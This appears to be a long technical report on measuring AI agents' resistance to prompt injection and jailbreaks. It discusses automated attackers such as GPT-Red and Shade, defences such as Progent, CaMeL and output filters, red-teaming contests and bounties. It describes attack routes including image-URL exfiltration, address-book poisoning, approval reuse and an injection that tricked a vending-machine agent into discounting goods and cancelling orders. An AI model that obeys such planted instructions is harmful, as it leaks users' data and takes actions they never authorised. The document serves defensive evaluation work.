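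Other patterns would fit three points just as well. The remaining scenarios might be very hard rather than impossible, in which case the success rate would keep rising slowly over thousands of attempts. The figures therefore don't establish that 63% is a ceiling, or that success "climbs toward certainty under repetition", as Narisetty and colleagues put it. To support a claim about a thousand attempts, a developer has to test that many.

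Anthropic's system card also has results for an adaptive attacker, Gray Swan's program Shade. In coding tasks with the model's extended thinking on, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 200 attempts would have succeeded 45% of the time. Even an attacker that learns can fall below the rate expected from independent attempts if most of its successes come from a few weak scenarios.

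The curve alone can't show how much an attacker learns from earlier attempts. To test this, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, gave the same attacking model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, where it could study each result before writing the next message. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Attackers that make the same number of attempts can therefore differ considerably in strength.

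More recent models do much better when attackers get only a few attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from July 2026 for a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 5.9% for Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison comes from Anthropic, whose own model had the lowest rate, though an outside firm built the benchmark. These rates can't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ.

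Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, the true success rate for the attacker in the test could still be 2.3%. Gemini 4 Argon's perfect record against three attackers is a reason not to assume the result would hold against a fourth.

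The Beam report gives Shade's success rate both per attempt and per scenario, with up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade's injections against Beam rarely worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios. A developer could describe the model as either resistant or easy to break, depending on which rate it published.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

Gray Swan's benchmark can give every model the same attacks, but a developer can also train its own attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company used on its browser agent. The attacker's successor, GPT-Red, came out in July 2026. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

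GPT-Red trains against defending models that are also learning. In each round, the training software picks a task for the defender, a place where an outsider could plant text, and a goal for the attacker. GPT-Red tries messages on the defender, observes the results and submits one final attack. It earns a reward if that attack works and stays within the rules. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. Training then adjusts both models, so each faces a stronger opponent in the next round.

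Early versions of the attacker faced only one defender and settled on a narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues then used several defenders, and the attacker learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Attacks found on one of nine models did not always work on the other eight, so a developer who tests a new model with attacks collected from an older one may miss some of the new model's weaknesses.

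OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its automated attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios taken from a public contest, against 13% for human attackers. People beat the search attack in the contest reported by Nasr and colleagues. The results may differ partly because Nasr and colleagues pooled the successes of all their participants, while OpenAI's figure for people appears to be an average. GPT-Red could also query the defender as it worked. The paper doesn't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, who may think of kinds of attack that it would not try.

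OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office and takes messages from customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

The evidence about defence is harder to interpret because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it with GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attack comes in the chat. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the contest scenarios, under 4% of its attempts succeeded. Those scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but it had trained against the same attacker. GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on attacks, datasets and a field of work that OpenAI had kept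 out of training.

The benchmark figures quoted by Schneier on Security are also less favourable. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5, whereas OpenAI's tests showed a clear improvement from each model to the next. The results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI averages over attempts and the benchmark counts a success in any of 15. But a model that had learned to resist injection in general should have clearly improved on both measures, so some of what GPT-5.6 learned may be specific to GPT-Red.

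### What to state about the attacker

The first version of the mail assistant's test record listed the attacker as two specialists with 40 hours and 520 messages. An automated attacker needs a longer entry, because seemingly minor details can greatly change the result.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of memory by letting the swarm add each successful strategy to its library and use it in later scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon attacking, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks in 35% of scenarios when the library stayed empty, but only 5% when it started empty and grew during the test. The main results, including the 66% for Gemini 4 Argon, come from tests with a library that didn't grow, so an attacker that learned from one scenario to the next might well have succeeded more often.

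The maker of the mail assistant could describe its attacker as follows. For each item, the last column gives a result from the studies above that depended on it.

| Item | Entry for the mail assistant | What it changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The text of one incoming email; no access to the user's own instructions | GPT-Red earns nothing for an attack outside its permitted area |
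| Knowledge | Full description of the filter | Success against MELON: 76% without the design, 95% with it |
| Feedback | Outgoing mail and the assistant's visible reasoning; no filter scores | Gemini 4 Argon's resistance: 100% with reasoning hidden, 92% with it visible |
| Attacking model | Exact version, release date, reasoning setting and date of the test | Gemini 4 Argon's resistance: 100% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 87% against itself |
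| Preparation | Strategies from last year's test; no training against this assistant, and no training of the assistant against this attacker | Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to its own attacks: 91% with an empty library, 73% with a full one |
| Method | 16 agents that share notes, revise after each result and remember earlier scenarios | Resistance of 35% without memory, 5% with it |
| Budget | 320 messages per scenario on a private copy, then one on the live product; total computing cost | Gemini 4 Argon's resistance: 87% after 150 queries, 66% after 320 |
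| Unit of success | A scenario in which any message causes an unauthorised email; the rate per message given separately | Shade's attempts on Beam rarely worked, but most scenarios fell |

The entry on preparation covers the training of both the attacker and the model being tested. Shade may have had too little training against Beam, while GPT-5.6 had been trained extensively against the attacker used to test it. In either case, the attack success rate is lower than a fresh, equally strong attacker would achieve.

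The maker should also publish results at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 320 messages. If the attack success rate is still rising at the largest budget, as it was for Gemini 4 Argon, the buyer knows that a few more messages would probably have led to more successful attacks. In AI4I's jailbreak tests, by contrast, rewrites after the first two added little.

### Why a good result goes out of date

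A successful attack remains evidence against the version of the product it broke, but a failed attack becomes weaker evidence of security over time, even if the product doesn't change, because a better attacker may succeed next year. Gemini 4 Argon would still have a perfect record if its attackers had been no stronger than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The decline may not be gradual. Averaged over the seven defenders, resistance within 150 queries was 42.1% against both Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 38.7% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 23.1% against Gemini 4 Argon. A developer who retested with each Flash model might have concluded that results stay valid for a long time. A fixed expiry period, such as a year, could therefore be too long or too short, and it is better to retest when a markedly stronger model is released.

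Developers might spot such a model by its skill at other kinds of hacking. Kurakin and colleagues compared five models' success as attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Gemini 4 Argon had by far the highest score, 87.4%, and was the best attacker. Among the other four, scores and attack success were only loosely related. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, yet they did about equally well at attacking Gemini 4 Argon. Five models are too few to set a threshold, but a jump as large as Gemini 4 Argon's would be easy to notice.

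Stronger attackers also make it difficult to tell whether products are improving. With extended thinking on, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted all of Shade's attacks in computer-use tasks, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and promised stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that the next version, Opus 4.6, had an attack success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts in a graphical interface, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The results for the two versions don't show whether the new model was weaker or the attacker was stronger.

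The perfect score was also weaker evidence than it looked. Anthropic and VentureBeat report rates for 200 attempts in this setting that are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. If no attack succeeded in 14 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 19%.

The remedy is to test old and new versions of a product with both old and new attackers. If the old attacker does equally well against both versions of the mail assistant, and the new attacker does better than the old one against both, the attacker has improved and the assistant probably hasn't changed much. Wallace and colleagues used this method to check GPT-Red's training and found that later attackers did better against nearly all versions of the defender. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out a similar framework for tracking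 Gemini's resistance to adaptive attacks over time. The maker of the mail assistant would have to keep working copies of old assistants and old attackers, which is hard if it rents the models behind them.

### Is such an attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues want testers to have unlimited computing power. The maker of a mail assistant may object that no thief will hire a cluster of processors to read someone's bank statements. The objection has some merit for older methods. One well-known gradient attack sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

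It has much less force against the newer ones. Gemini 4 Argon broke a third of the scenarios on the strongest defender in its study, using at most 320 queries each. A user would notice 320 strange emails, but an attacker can buy a copy of the assistant, practise on their own mailbox and send the victim only the message that worked. GPT-Red attacked the vending machine in the same way. Limiting how many messages a stranger may send protects users only if the limit also applies to practice, so the statement of attacker capability needs separate budgets for the private copy and the live product.

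These tests are less realistic about the attacker's access. A thief normally can't see a filter's confidence scores or train an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red. That may change, since a company's private attacker gives some idea of what ordinary criminals will be able to rent or download later. The downloadable models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could already break a few scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon.

A sensible maker would test the assistant twice. The first test would use an attacker with the access and budget of a plausible thief, and its result would decide whether the assistant is fit to sell. The second would use the strongest attacker the maker could obtain. If the assistant passes the first test and fails the second, the maker knows that the assistant's safety depends on thieves not getting better tools, and can plan an early retest. If it passes both, the maker can wait longer before retesting,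 but still can't claim that the assistant would resist attackers stronger than the one in the second test.

### Attack tools that outsiders cannot run

Other researchers usually can't repeat a strong adaptive test to check its result. Kurakin and colleagues report that most developers of adaptive attackers share neither the code nor the attacking models, because they fear misuse. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company for the same reason. The fear is reasonable, since a tool that breaks nearly every model it is used against would also be useful to criminals.

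Prompt Siren, from Facebook's researchers, was the only reproducible open-source attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could find. It broke two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on. A version of their own swarm, with GLM-5.3 as the attacking model, broke six within 25 queries. A difference of four scenarios could easily be chance, so the comparison is weak evidence that their method is better. It does show how little an outsider can learn from the public tool, because Gemini 3.6 Flash looks fairly secure against it but failed badly in the main experiment, where the outside defences were off and the attackers had far more queries.

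A shared private attacker is a partial solution. Gray Swan runs Shade for several developers, so their results come from the same source and nobody has to publish the tool. But Gray Swan keeps improving Shade, so the company would have to save a copy of each version for anyone to repeat an old test.

Developers can also disclose how strong an attacker is without releasing it, by publishing its results against models that anyone can use. If the mail assistant's maker reports that its attacker broke 95 of 100 scenarios on a named public model, others can run their own attackers on that model and compare. The reference model has to be about as hard to break as the product, because an attacker that does well against an easier model may still miss failures in a harder one. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 89 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in the same experiment it found none of the failures that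 Gemini 4 Argon later found in itself.

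## Tests of rules enforced outside the model

An automated attacker searches for wording that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. If ordinary code decides which actions are allowed, the attack can still fail after the model follows them, because the model can only propose an email and the code can refuse to send it. The maker of the mail assistant could then claim that no email goes to a stranger's address even when the model follows a planted instruction. The maker would support this claim with an argument about the design, and use tests mainly to check the argument's premises.

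### A rule for outgoing mail

Suppose a user types "Summarise this week's invoices and send the summary to my accountant", followed by the accountant's address. The maker has put a checking program between the model and its tools. The program applies a fixed policy that treats any address the user did not supply as untrusted.

1. Before the assistant opens any mail, the program saves the accountant's address in a list of permitted recipients.
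2. The assistant reads the inbox, where a thief's message tells it to forward the latest bank statement.
3. The model obeys and proposes a call to the sending tool, with the thief's address as the recipient.
4. The program doesn't find that address in the list, so it refuses the call and returns an error.
5. The model goes back to the user's task and proposes sending the summary to the accountant, which the program allows.

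The thief can reword the message as often as he likes without changing step 4, because the program checks only the proposed call.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any change that adds permissions needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval.

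CaMeL, another system from 2025, tracks where each value came from and checks the origin of each argument before it allows a tool call. As Ma, Li and colleagues explain in *AutoDojo* (2026), one model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task, while a second model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. The separation matters because, if a single model read an email and then wrote an address, nobody could reliably tell where it got the address.

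### What the argument assumes

The argument for the mail rule has three premises: every outgoing message passes through the program, the list contains only addresses the user chose, and the rule forbids the right things. If all three are true, a thief with unlimited attempts still can't get the assistant to email him, but each can easily be false.

The first fails if data can leave by another route. For example, the assistant might show the user a summary containing an image stored on the thief's server, with an account number in the image's web address. The user's computer would send the number to that server when it fetched the image, and the program would have no email to check.

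The second fails if the maker trusts the user's address book and the address book automatically saves everyone who writes to the user. A thief could then get onto the list by sending a harmless first message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes the same point about a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

The third fails if the user asks the assistant to answer a stranger's question. The stranger then becomes a permitted recipient, and an instruction in his email could get the assistant to add the bank statement to its reply. The maker needs a second rule that limits what a message to a stranger may contain.

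Dongol used a proof checker to establish what such designs can guarantee. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but whose model never obeys planted instructions. The agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. The main theorem is that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that secret data doesn't affect when the model obeys.

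The mail assistant would therefore have to lose access to its sending tool as soon as it opened the inbox. This would stop the thief but also keep the summary from reaching the accountant. Dongol notes that a program that refuses every call is secure by this definition, so developers have to measure separately whether the agent still does its job.

The theorem covers only agents that settle their plan before reading untrusted text. It excludes agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, which is how NIST describes an agent. It also excludes injections that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data, such as deleting mail.

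Asking the user to approve each email would let the assistant keep its sending tool, but an approval can be applied to the wrong email. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply and the program then permits the next email, whatever it contains. If the model obeys a planted instruction before sending the reply, the thief's email uses up the approval. The program can prevent this by tying the approval to the exact text and recipient.

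### Testing the check without the model

The most direct way to test the checking program is without the model. A tester can write a script that proposes forbidden calls, as a model under the thief's complete control might, and record which ones the program allows. A program with fixed rules returns the same result for the same call every time, so the tester needs to try each call only once.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested four checking programs on 33 variants of harmful calls.

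| What the program checks | Harmful variants allowed, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool is on a list | 27 |
| The tool and its arguments, with simple checks | 18 |
| The tool and its arguments, with hardened checks | 6 |
| Whether the user's task needs the call, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 |

Some variants hid a forbidden recipient in a list, which could get past a program that checks only the first recipient. The simple and hardened checks performed about equally well against attackers who didn't vary the arguments. In a simulation where the attacker did vary them, 84.6% of attacks succeeded against the simple checks and 30.8% against the hardened ones. A maker who tested only with a fixed set of emails could easily choose the weaker program.

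Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the checks with two small open-weight models and fixed attacks. With the strictest program in place, the larger model proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, but the attack succeeded in 7.7%. All the successes came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. Stricter checks on the arguments can't prevent this, because the call itself is permitted.

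Missing rules are another weakness. In a simulation of a model that always obeys the attacker, average harm on a ten-point scale rose from 0.69 with a complete set of rules to 1.62 when each rule had a one in five chance of being missing.

Human approval did badly without a checking program. In the simulation, a reviewer who never tired and caught 90% of bad requests still let a severe action through in 92.6% of episodes, because the attacker could keep asking. The mail assistant's maker could easily limit the number of requests. The 92.6% figure depends on the simulation's assumptions about reviewers.

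### CaMeL and Progent under attack

Published results for these systems usually come from tests of the whole agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, with no successful injections of the kind it was built to stop. The developers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak. In one, the attacker triggers an error that reveals something about the data.

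Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. They automatically approved every proposed change to the rules, to imitate a careless user. This makes the test harder, but it also removes the protection that Progent's proof provides, because the proof concerns changes made without approval. The 1.0% result so depends heavily on how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The rate was zero when a careful person reviewed the rules. The main test used fixed attacks and left out two goals that only steered the user towards a different hotel.

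If a language model writes the rules, an attacker can try to manipulate it into weakening them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool's results could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested a different system, CoDA, with an adaptive attack. Against versions of CoDA in which a language model selected the policy, the attack succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios but in none of the scenarios from three other suites.

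Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this weakness in Progent. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. Their hand-written adaptive attack presented the attacker's request as a step the user had already authorised, so that the model would add a rule allowing it. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs.

| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
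|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (team chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

Excluding the workspace suite, where attacks failed even with no defence, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The adaptive attack probably did worse than the standard one because the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues call the result "one small-scale data point", which is a fair description because they tested one handwritten attack on one weak model.

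Ma and colleagues later ran a broader test. Their program, AutoDojo, used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, with only the number of successes as feedback. Across five target models, attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL and between 0.5% and 7.7% against Progent. On one of those models, the same method raised the success rate against the detector PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. CaMeL's few failures were all in the travel suite, which includes the hotel goals that Shi and colleagues excluded, so some of the successful attacks may not have required a forbidden call.

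These results are good evidence that rules outside the model are harder to beat than filters that look for suspicious text. But AutoDojo's attacker had no information about which defence it faced, and it had far fewer attempts than the swarm that Kurakin and colleagues used against Gemini. An attacker with that information and more attempts might do better, especially against the model that writes Progent's rules.

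The loss of useful work was also much larger than CaMeL's original figures suggest. When not under attack, agents using CaMeL completed between 26% and 53% of tasks, 25 to 51 percentage points less than the same models without it. The original figure of 77% came from a different model, OpenAI's o3. *AgentDyn* (2026) has more open-ended tasks, in which an agent has to change its plan according to what it finds. Ma and colleagues report that agents using CaMeL completed none of these tasks and that no attacks succeeded. Agents using Progent completed fewer than 7%, compared with 47% and 37% for the two models without a defence.

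### A filter that protected three strings

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, including one with no defence, using more than 20,000 attacks. Here the attacker was the user, who tried to get a chatbot to reveal secrets in its system prompt. A language model wrote ten attacks per round and learned from the replies. With each of five defences used alone, such as warnings in the prompt or screening of the user's input, the chatbot revealed most or all of the secrets after 39 to 277 rounds. Only two configurations had no leaks, across a reported 15,000 attacks on the two. Both included an output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt.

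The result covers only exact copies of three fixed secrets: a login token, a database ID and an escalation code. Both the filter and the program that judged whether a secret had leaked looked for exact matches. If the model had encoded the token or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let the reply through and the judge would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Because the filter and the judge searched for almost the same text, a clean result was close to guaranteed, whatever the attacker did.

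The number of attacks is also unclear, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. Under Kaur's counting method, the six runs would be six trials either way. The paper recommends Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing and employs most of the researchers.

An output filter would be less useful for the mail assistant, because a bank statement isn't a fixed string that the maker knows in advance, and the model can describe its contents in many ways. For passwords, Deep and colleagues suggest a better design, in which a separate service uses the passwords and they stay out of the prompt, so the model can't reveal them.

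### How the test record changes

The maker can still use the four entries of its test record, but a claim about the rule needs different information than a claim about the model does.

| Entry | What the maker might write for the mail rule |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Versions of the checking program and the rules; every route by which data can leave, with the check on each; everyone who can add to the list of permitted addresses |
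| Attacker capability | Complete control over what the model proposes and full knowledge of the rules; 40 hours to look for mistakes in the program; at most two approval requests per task |
| Acceptable result | The program allows no forbidden call, and the assistant completes at least 90% of a fixed set of ordinary tasks |
| Review triggers | A new tool, rule, trusted source or approval process; any forbidden call that gets through |

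Zero forbidden calls is a reasonable pass mark, because the maker claims that such calls are impossible and a single one would disprove the claim. The attack budget limits only the search for mistakes in the program and the number of chances to mislead the user. A new version of the model doesn't affect the argument for the rule, as long as no model writes the rules or labels the data. The new version can still affect harms that the rule allows, such as a misleading summary or a false figure in an email to the accountant. For those harms, the maker still has to attack the model and count how often it fails.

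## Human attackers and the effort they need

For harms that no rule can block, the maker of the mail assistant has to decide who should attack the model. A program can write messages more cheaply than a person, but in the test of twelve defences, people found failures that the search attack missed. The maker could hire specialists, hold a public contest or pay outsiders for the attacks they report. Whichever it chooses, the result will depend on the attackers' skill, what they are paid for and how long they keep trying.

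### A contest with 464 attackers

The results of the largest published contest on indirect prompt injection appeared in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan ran the contest with government institutes and several of the developers whose models were attacked.

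In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task for a user. The contestant wrote part of an email, file or web page that the agent was about to read, and the agent then took one more turn. In one scenario, the user had asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The contestant's text, in a marketing email, had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

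To succeed, an attack usually had to do harm and hide it. Concealment matters because a user who learns of an attack immediately can still limit the damage, for example by calling the bank. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 for each. One criterion was always that the reply gave no sign of the attack. Nine of the 41 scenarios used only the program or only the language model.

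The requirement lowers the success rates considerably. The table compares the most and least resistant models. Its first three rows exclude four pilot scenarios.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met all the criteria | 0.5% of 12,000 | 8.5% of 19,600 |
| Attempts that did the harm, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
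| Successful contest attacks that worked when rerun on this model | 2.5% | 45% |

The 2% for Opus 4.5 is an estimate, based on about 24% of its harmful actions also passing the second judge. The mail assistant's maker forbids every unauthorised email, even if the user doesn't notice it, so the second row is closer to what the maker needs to know.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. But a rate averaged over every attempt, including the clumsy ones, can't be an upper bound for a skilled attacker. Gray Swan's selected contest attacks, for example, broke Opus 4.5 on the first try 4.7% of the time. The contest also ran most models with extended thinking off and without developers' filters where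 possible, so it tested models rather than finished products.

### Skill, prizes and rules

The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. The researchers found five templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The most widely effective template, which presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

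A developer with a small test team can easily miss such a person. Ten people picked at random from the 464 would have had about an 8% chance of including at least one of those four. A developer would have better odds because it would hire for skill, but it can't be sure of hiring the person who will find the next template.

The published rate also depends on who takes part. If a thousand beginners had joined and failed, every model would have looked more secure. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and contestants saw the models under random names. Even so, a large number of successes may contain few distinct ideas, because the contest removed only exact duplicates and counted an attack again if one word had changed. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of successful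 attacks can be one attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The prizes totalled $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform in almost a year and earned $10,000. Some people enter such challenges for fun or to learn, but a thief who expects to empty a bank account has more reason to persist.

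The criteria for winning prizes matter as well as their size. Gray Swan (2025) paid out $171,800 in an earlier contest, in which 1.8 million attempts produced 62,000 successes. It gave prizes for the most breaks, for the first break of a particular model in a particular scenario, and for newcomers. A prize for the most breaks encourages people to use one template on the weakest models, while a prize for a first break encourages them to attack models that nobody has broken yet. First-break prizes are therefore more useful for testing a product that has resisted attack so far.

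Rules can also make a contest easier or harder than a real attack. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest against a mail assistant whose replies contestants could not read. One winner pointed out that a real attacker would practise first on his own account, where he could read the replies. If the maker holds such a contest, it should give each contestant a copy of the assistant and a mailbox to practise on.

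A contest that nobody wins is weak evidence of security if the attackers were unskilled. After about 6,000 public attempts to attack an AI assistant had failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still advised against using such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attempts of the same kind.

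### Later rounds and reused attacks

Gray Swan has repeated the contest with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. A larger challenge, IPI Black, began in October.

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, people broke the weakest chatbots within minutes and usually broke even the best within about a day. The top contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Attacking an agent now takes more technical work, such as setting up a website for it to visit, and Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. Fewer successful attacks could therefore mean that models have improved or that skilled attackers have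 left.

Developers can avoid that uncertainty by rerunning old attacks, which stay the same from one model to the next. For example, contest attacks reused on recent Gemini models succeeded less than 1% of the time. This shows that those models resist the old attacks, which is progress if earlier versions did not, but it is much weaker evidence that the same contestants would fail if they tried again.

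One reason is that laboratories could have trained on the attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.

The choice of attacks matters even more. Dziemian and colleagues built a set of 2,679 successful attacks, only 44 of which had broken Opus 4.5. Most of the others had worked on models that were easier to break, and such attacks seldom work on stronger models. None of the attacks that had broken the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. This is why only 2.5% of the set worked on Opus 4.5, even though people had broken it in more than a third of the scenarios. A new model no more secure than Opus 4.5 could have scored about the same without any training on the attacks.

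The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 are a harder test, because they worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A developer who reuses contest attacks should report results for the hardest ones separately and run each attack several times, since many failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken. Even a perfect score would only show that a model resists known attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests as valuable because people can find new attacks on models that resist the known ones, and automated attackers now do the same.

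### Measuring hours

Success rates per attempt give a careless message the same weight as an attack that took a week to develop. An alternative is to measure how long a skilled person needs to find an attack that works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) does this for two models released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to comply with requests about the misuse of biology. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time on the older model and over seven hours on the newer one, a roughly 40-fold increase. The jailbreaks got the models to comply with 98% and 89% of the requests, respectively.

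The comparison uses only one test of each model. On the older model, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, while the newer model required a new attack. Part of the increase in effort may therefore show only that the second developer had dealt with publicly known attacks. That would still help against novices, who are more likely to copy an attack than invent one. The AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

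The time attackers need for one kind of misuse is a poor guide to the time they need for another. On one model, experts took five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes to find one for requests in another field. On an open-weight model, they took about 20 minutes. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so its results measure how long safeguards delay attackers.

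More recently, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured effort in money, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, it found a more than hundredfold difference among four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The search ended at that figure, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $1 million.

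Hours of effort need to be interpreted with the same care. Suppose the maker's two specialists spend a combined 40 hours without finding a working injection. If their chance of success were the same in every hour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/40 successes per hour, at 95% confidence. Finding a working injection could therefore take as little as 13 hours of their combined work on average, so the maker can't claim that it takes 40. The constant chance is a rough assumption, because specialists learn as they go and also run out of ideas.

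Developers often report hours as a sign of diligence. Reflection, which makes Beam, paid for 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming across 13 categories of harm. The testing covered both the final model and variants of a model used in its training. An equal split would give about 115 hours per category, and only some of those would have been spent on the final model. Readers can see how much testing Reflection paid for, but they would need to know how long each successful attack took to judge how much effort Beam can withstand.

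### Bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, and a developer can keep one open long after hired testers have finished. IPI Black works this way for prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection put up $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new attack scenarios each week until 2 November 2026. According to the Beam report, contestants attack agents in the same software that companies use to run them. Kahn adds that models on the public platform have their guardrails on, unlike most of the models in the contest published in March. The results should therefore be better evidence about products, though Gray Swan still uses simulated environments to avoid harming anyone. The Beam report describes the challenge as under way and gives no results.

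Bounties for jailbreaks need a rule for which submissions earn payment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* defines a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as it would with no restrictions. The paper compares three ways to check the answers. The most realistic is to keep the correct answers from testers and penalise wrong submissions, because a criminal who follows bad instructions also loses time. The second is more lenient and was used in an Anthropic bounty, where testers did not know the answers in advance but could submit without penalty. The most lenient is to tell testers what a correct answer contains, so they know when the model has misled them. More lenient rules make the test harder for the developer to pass, because they give testers an advantage that real attackers lack.

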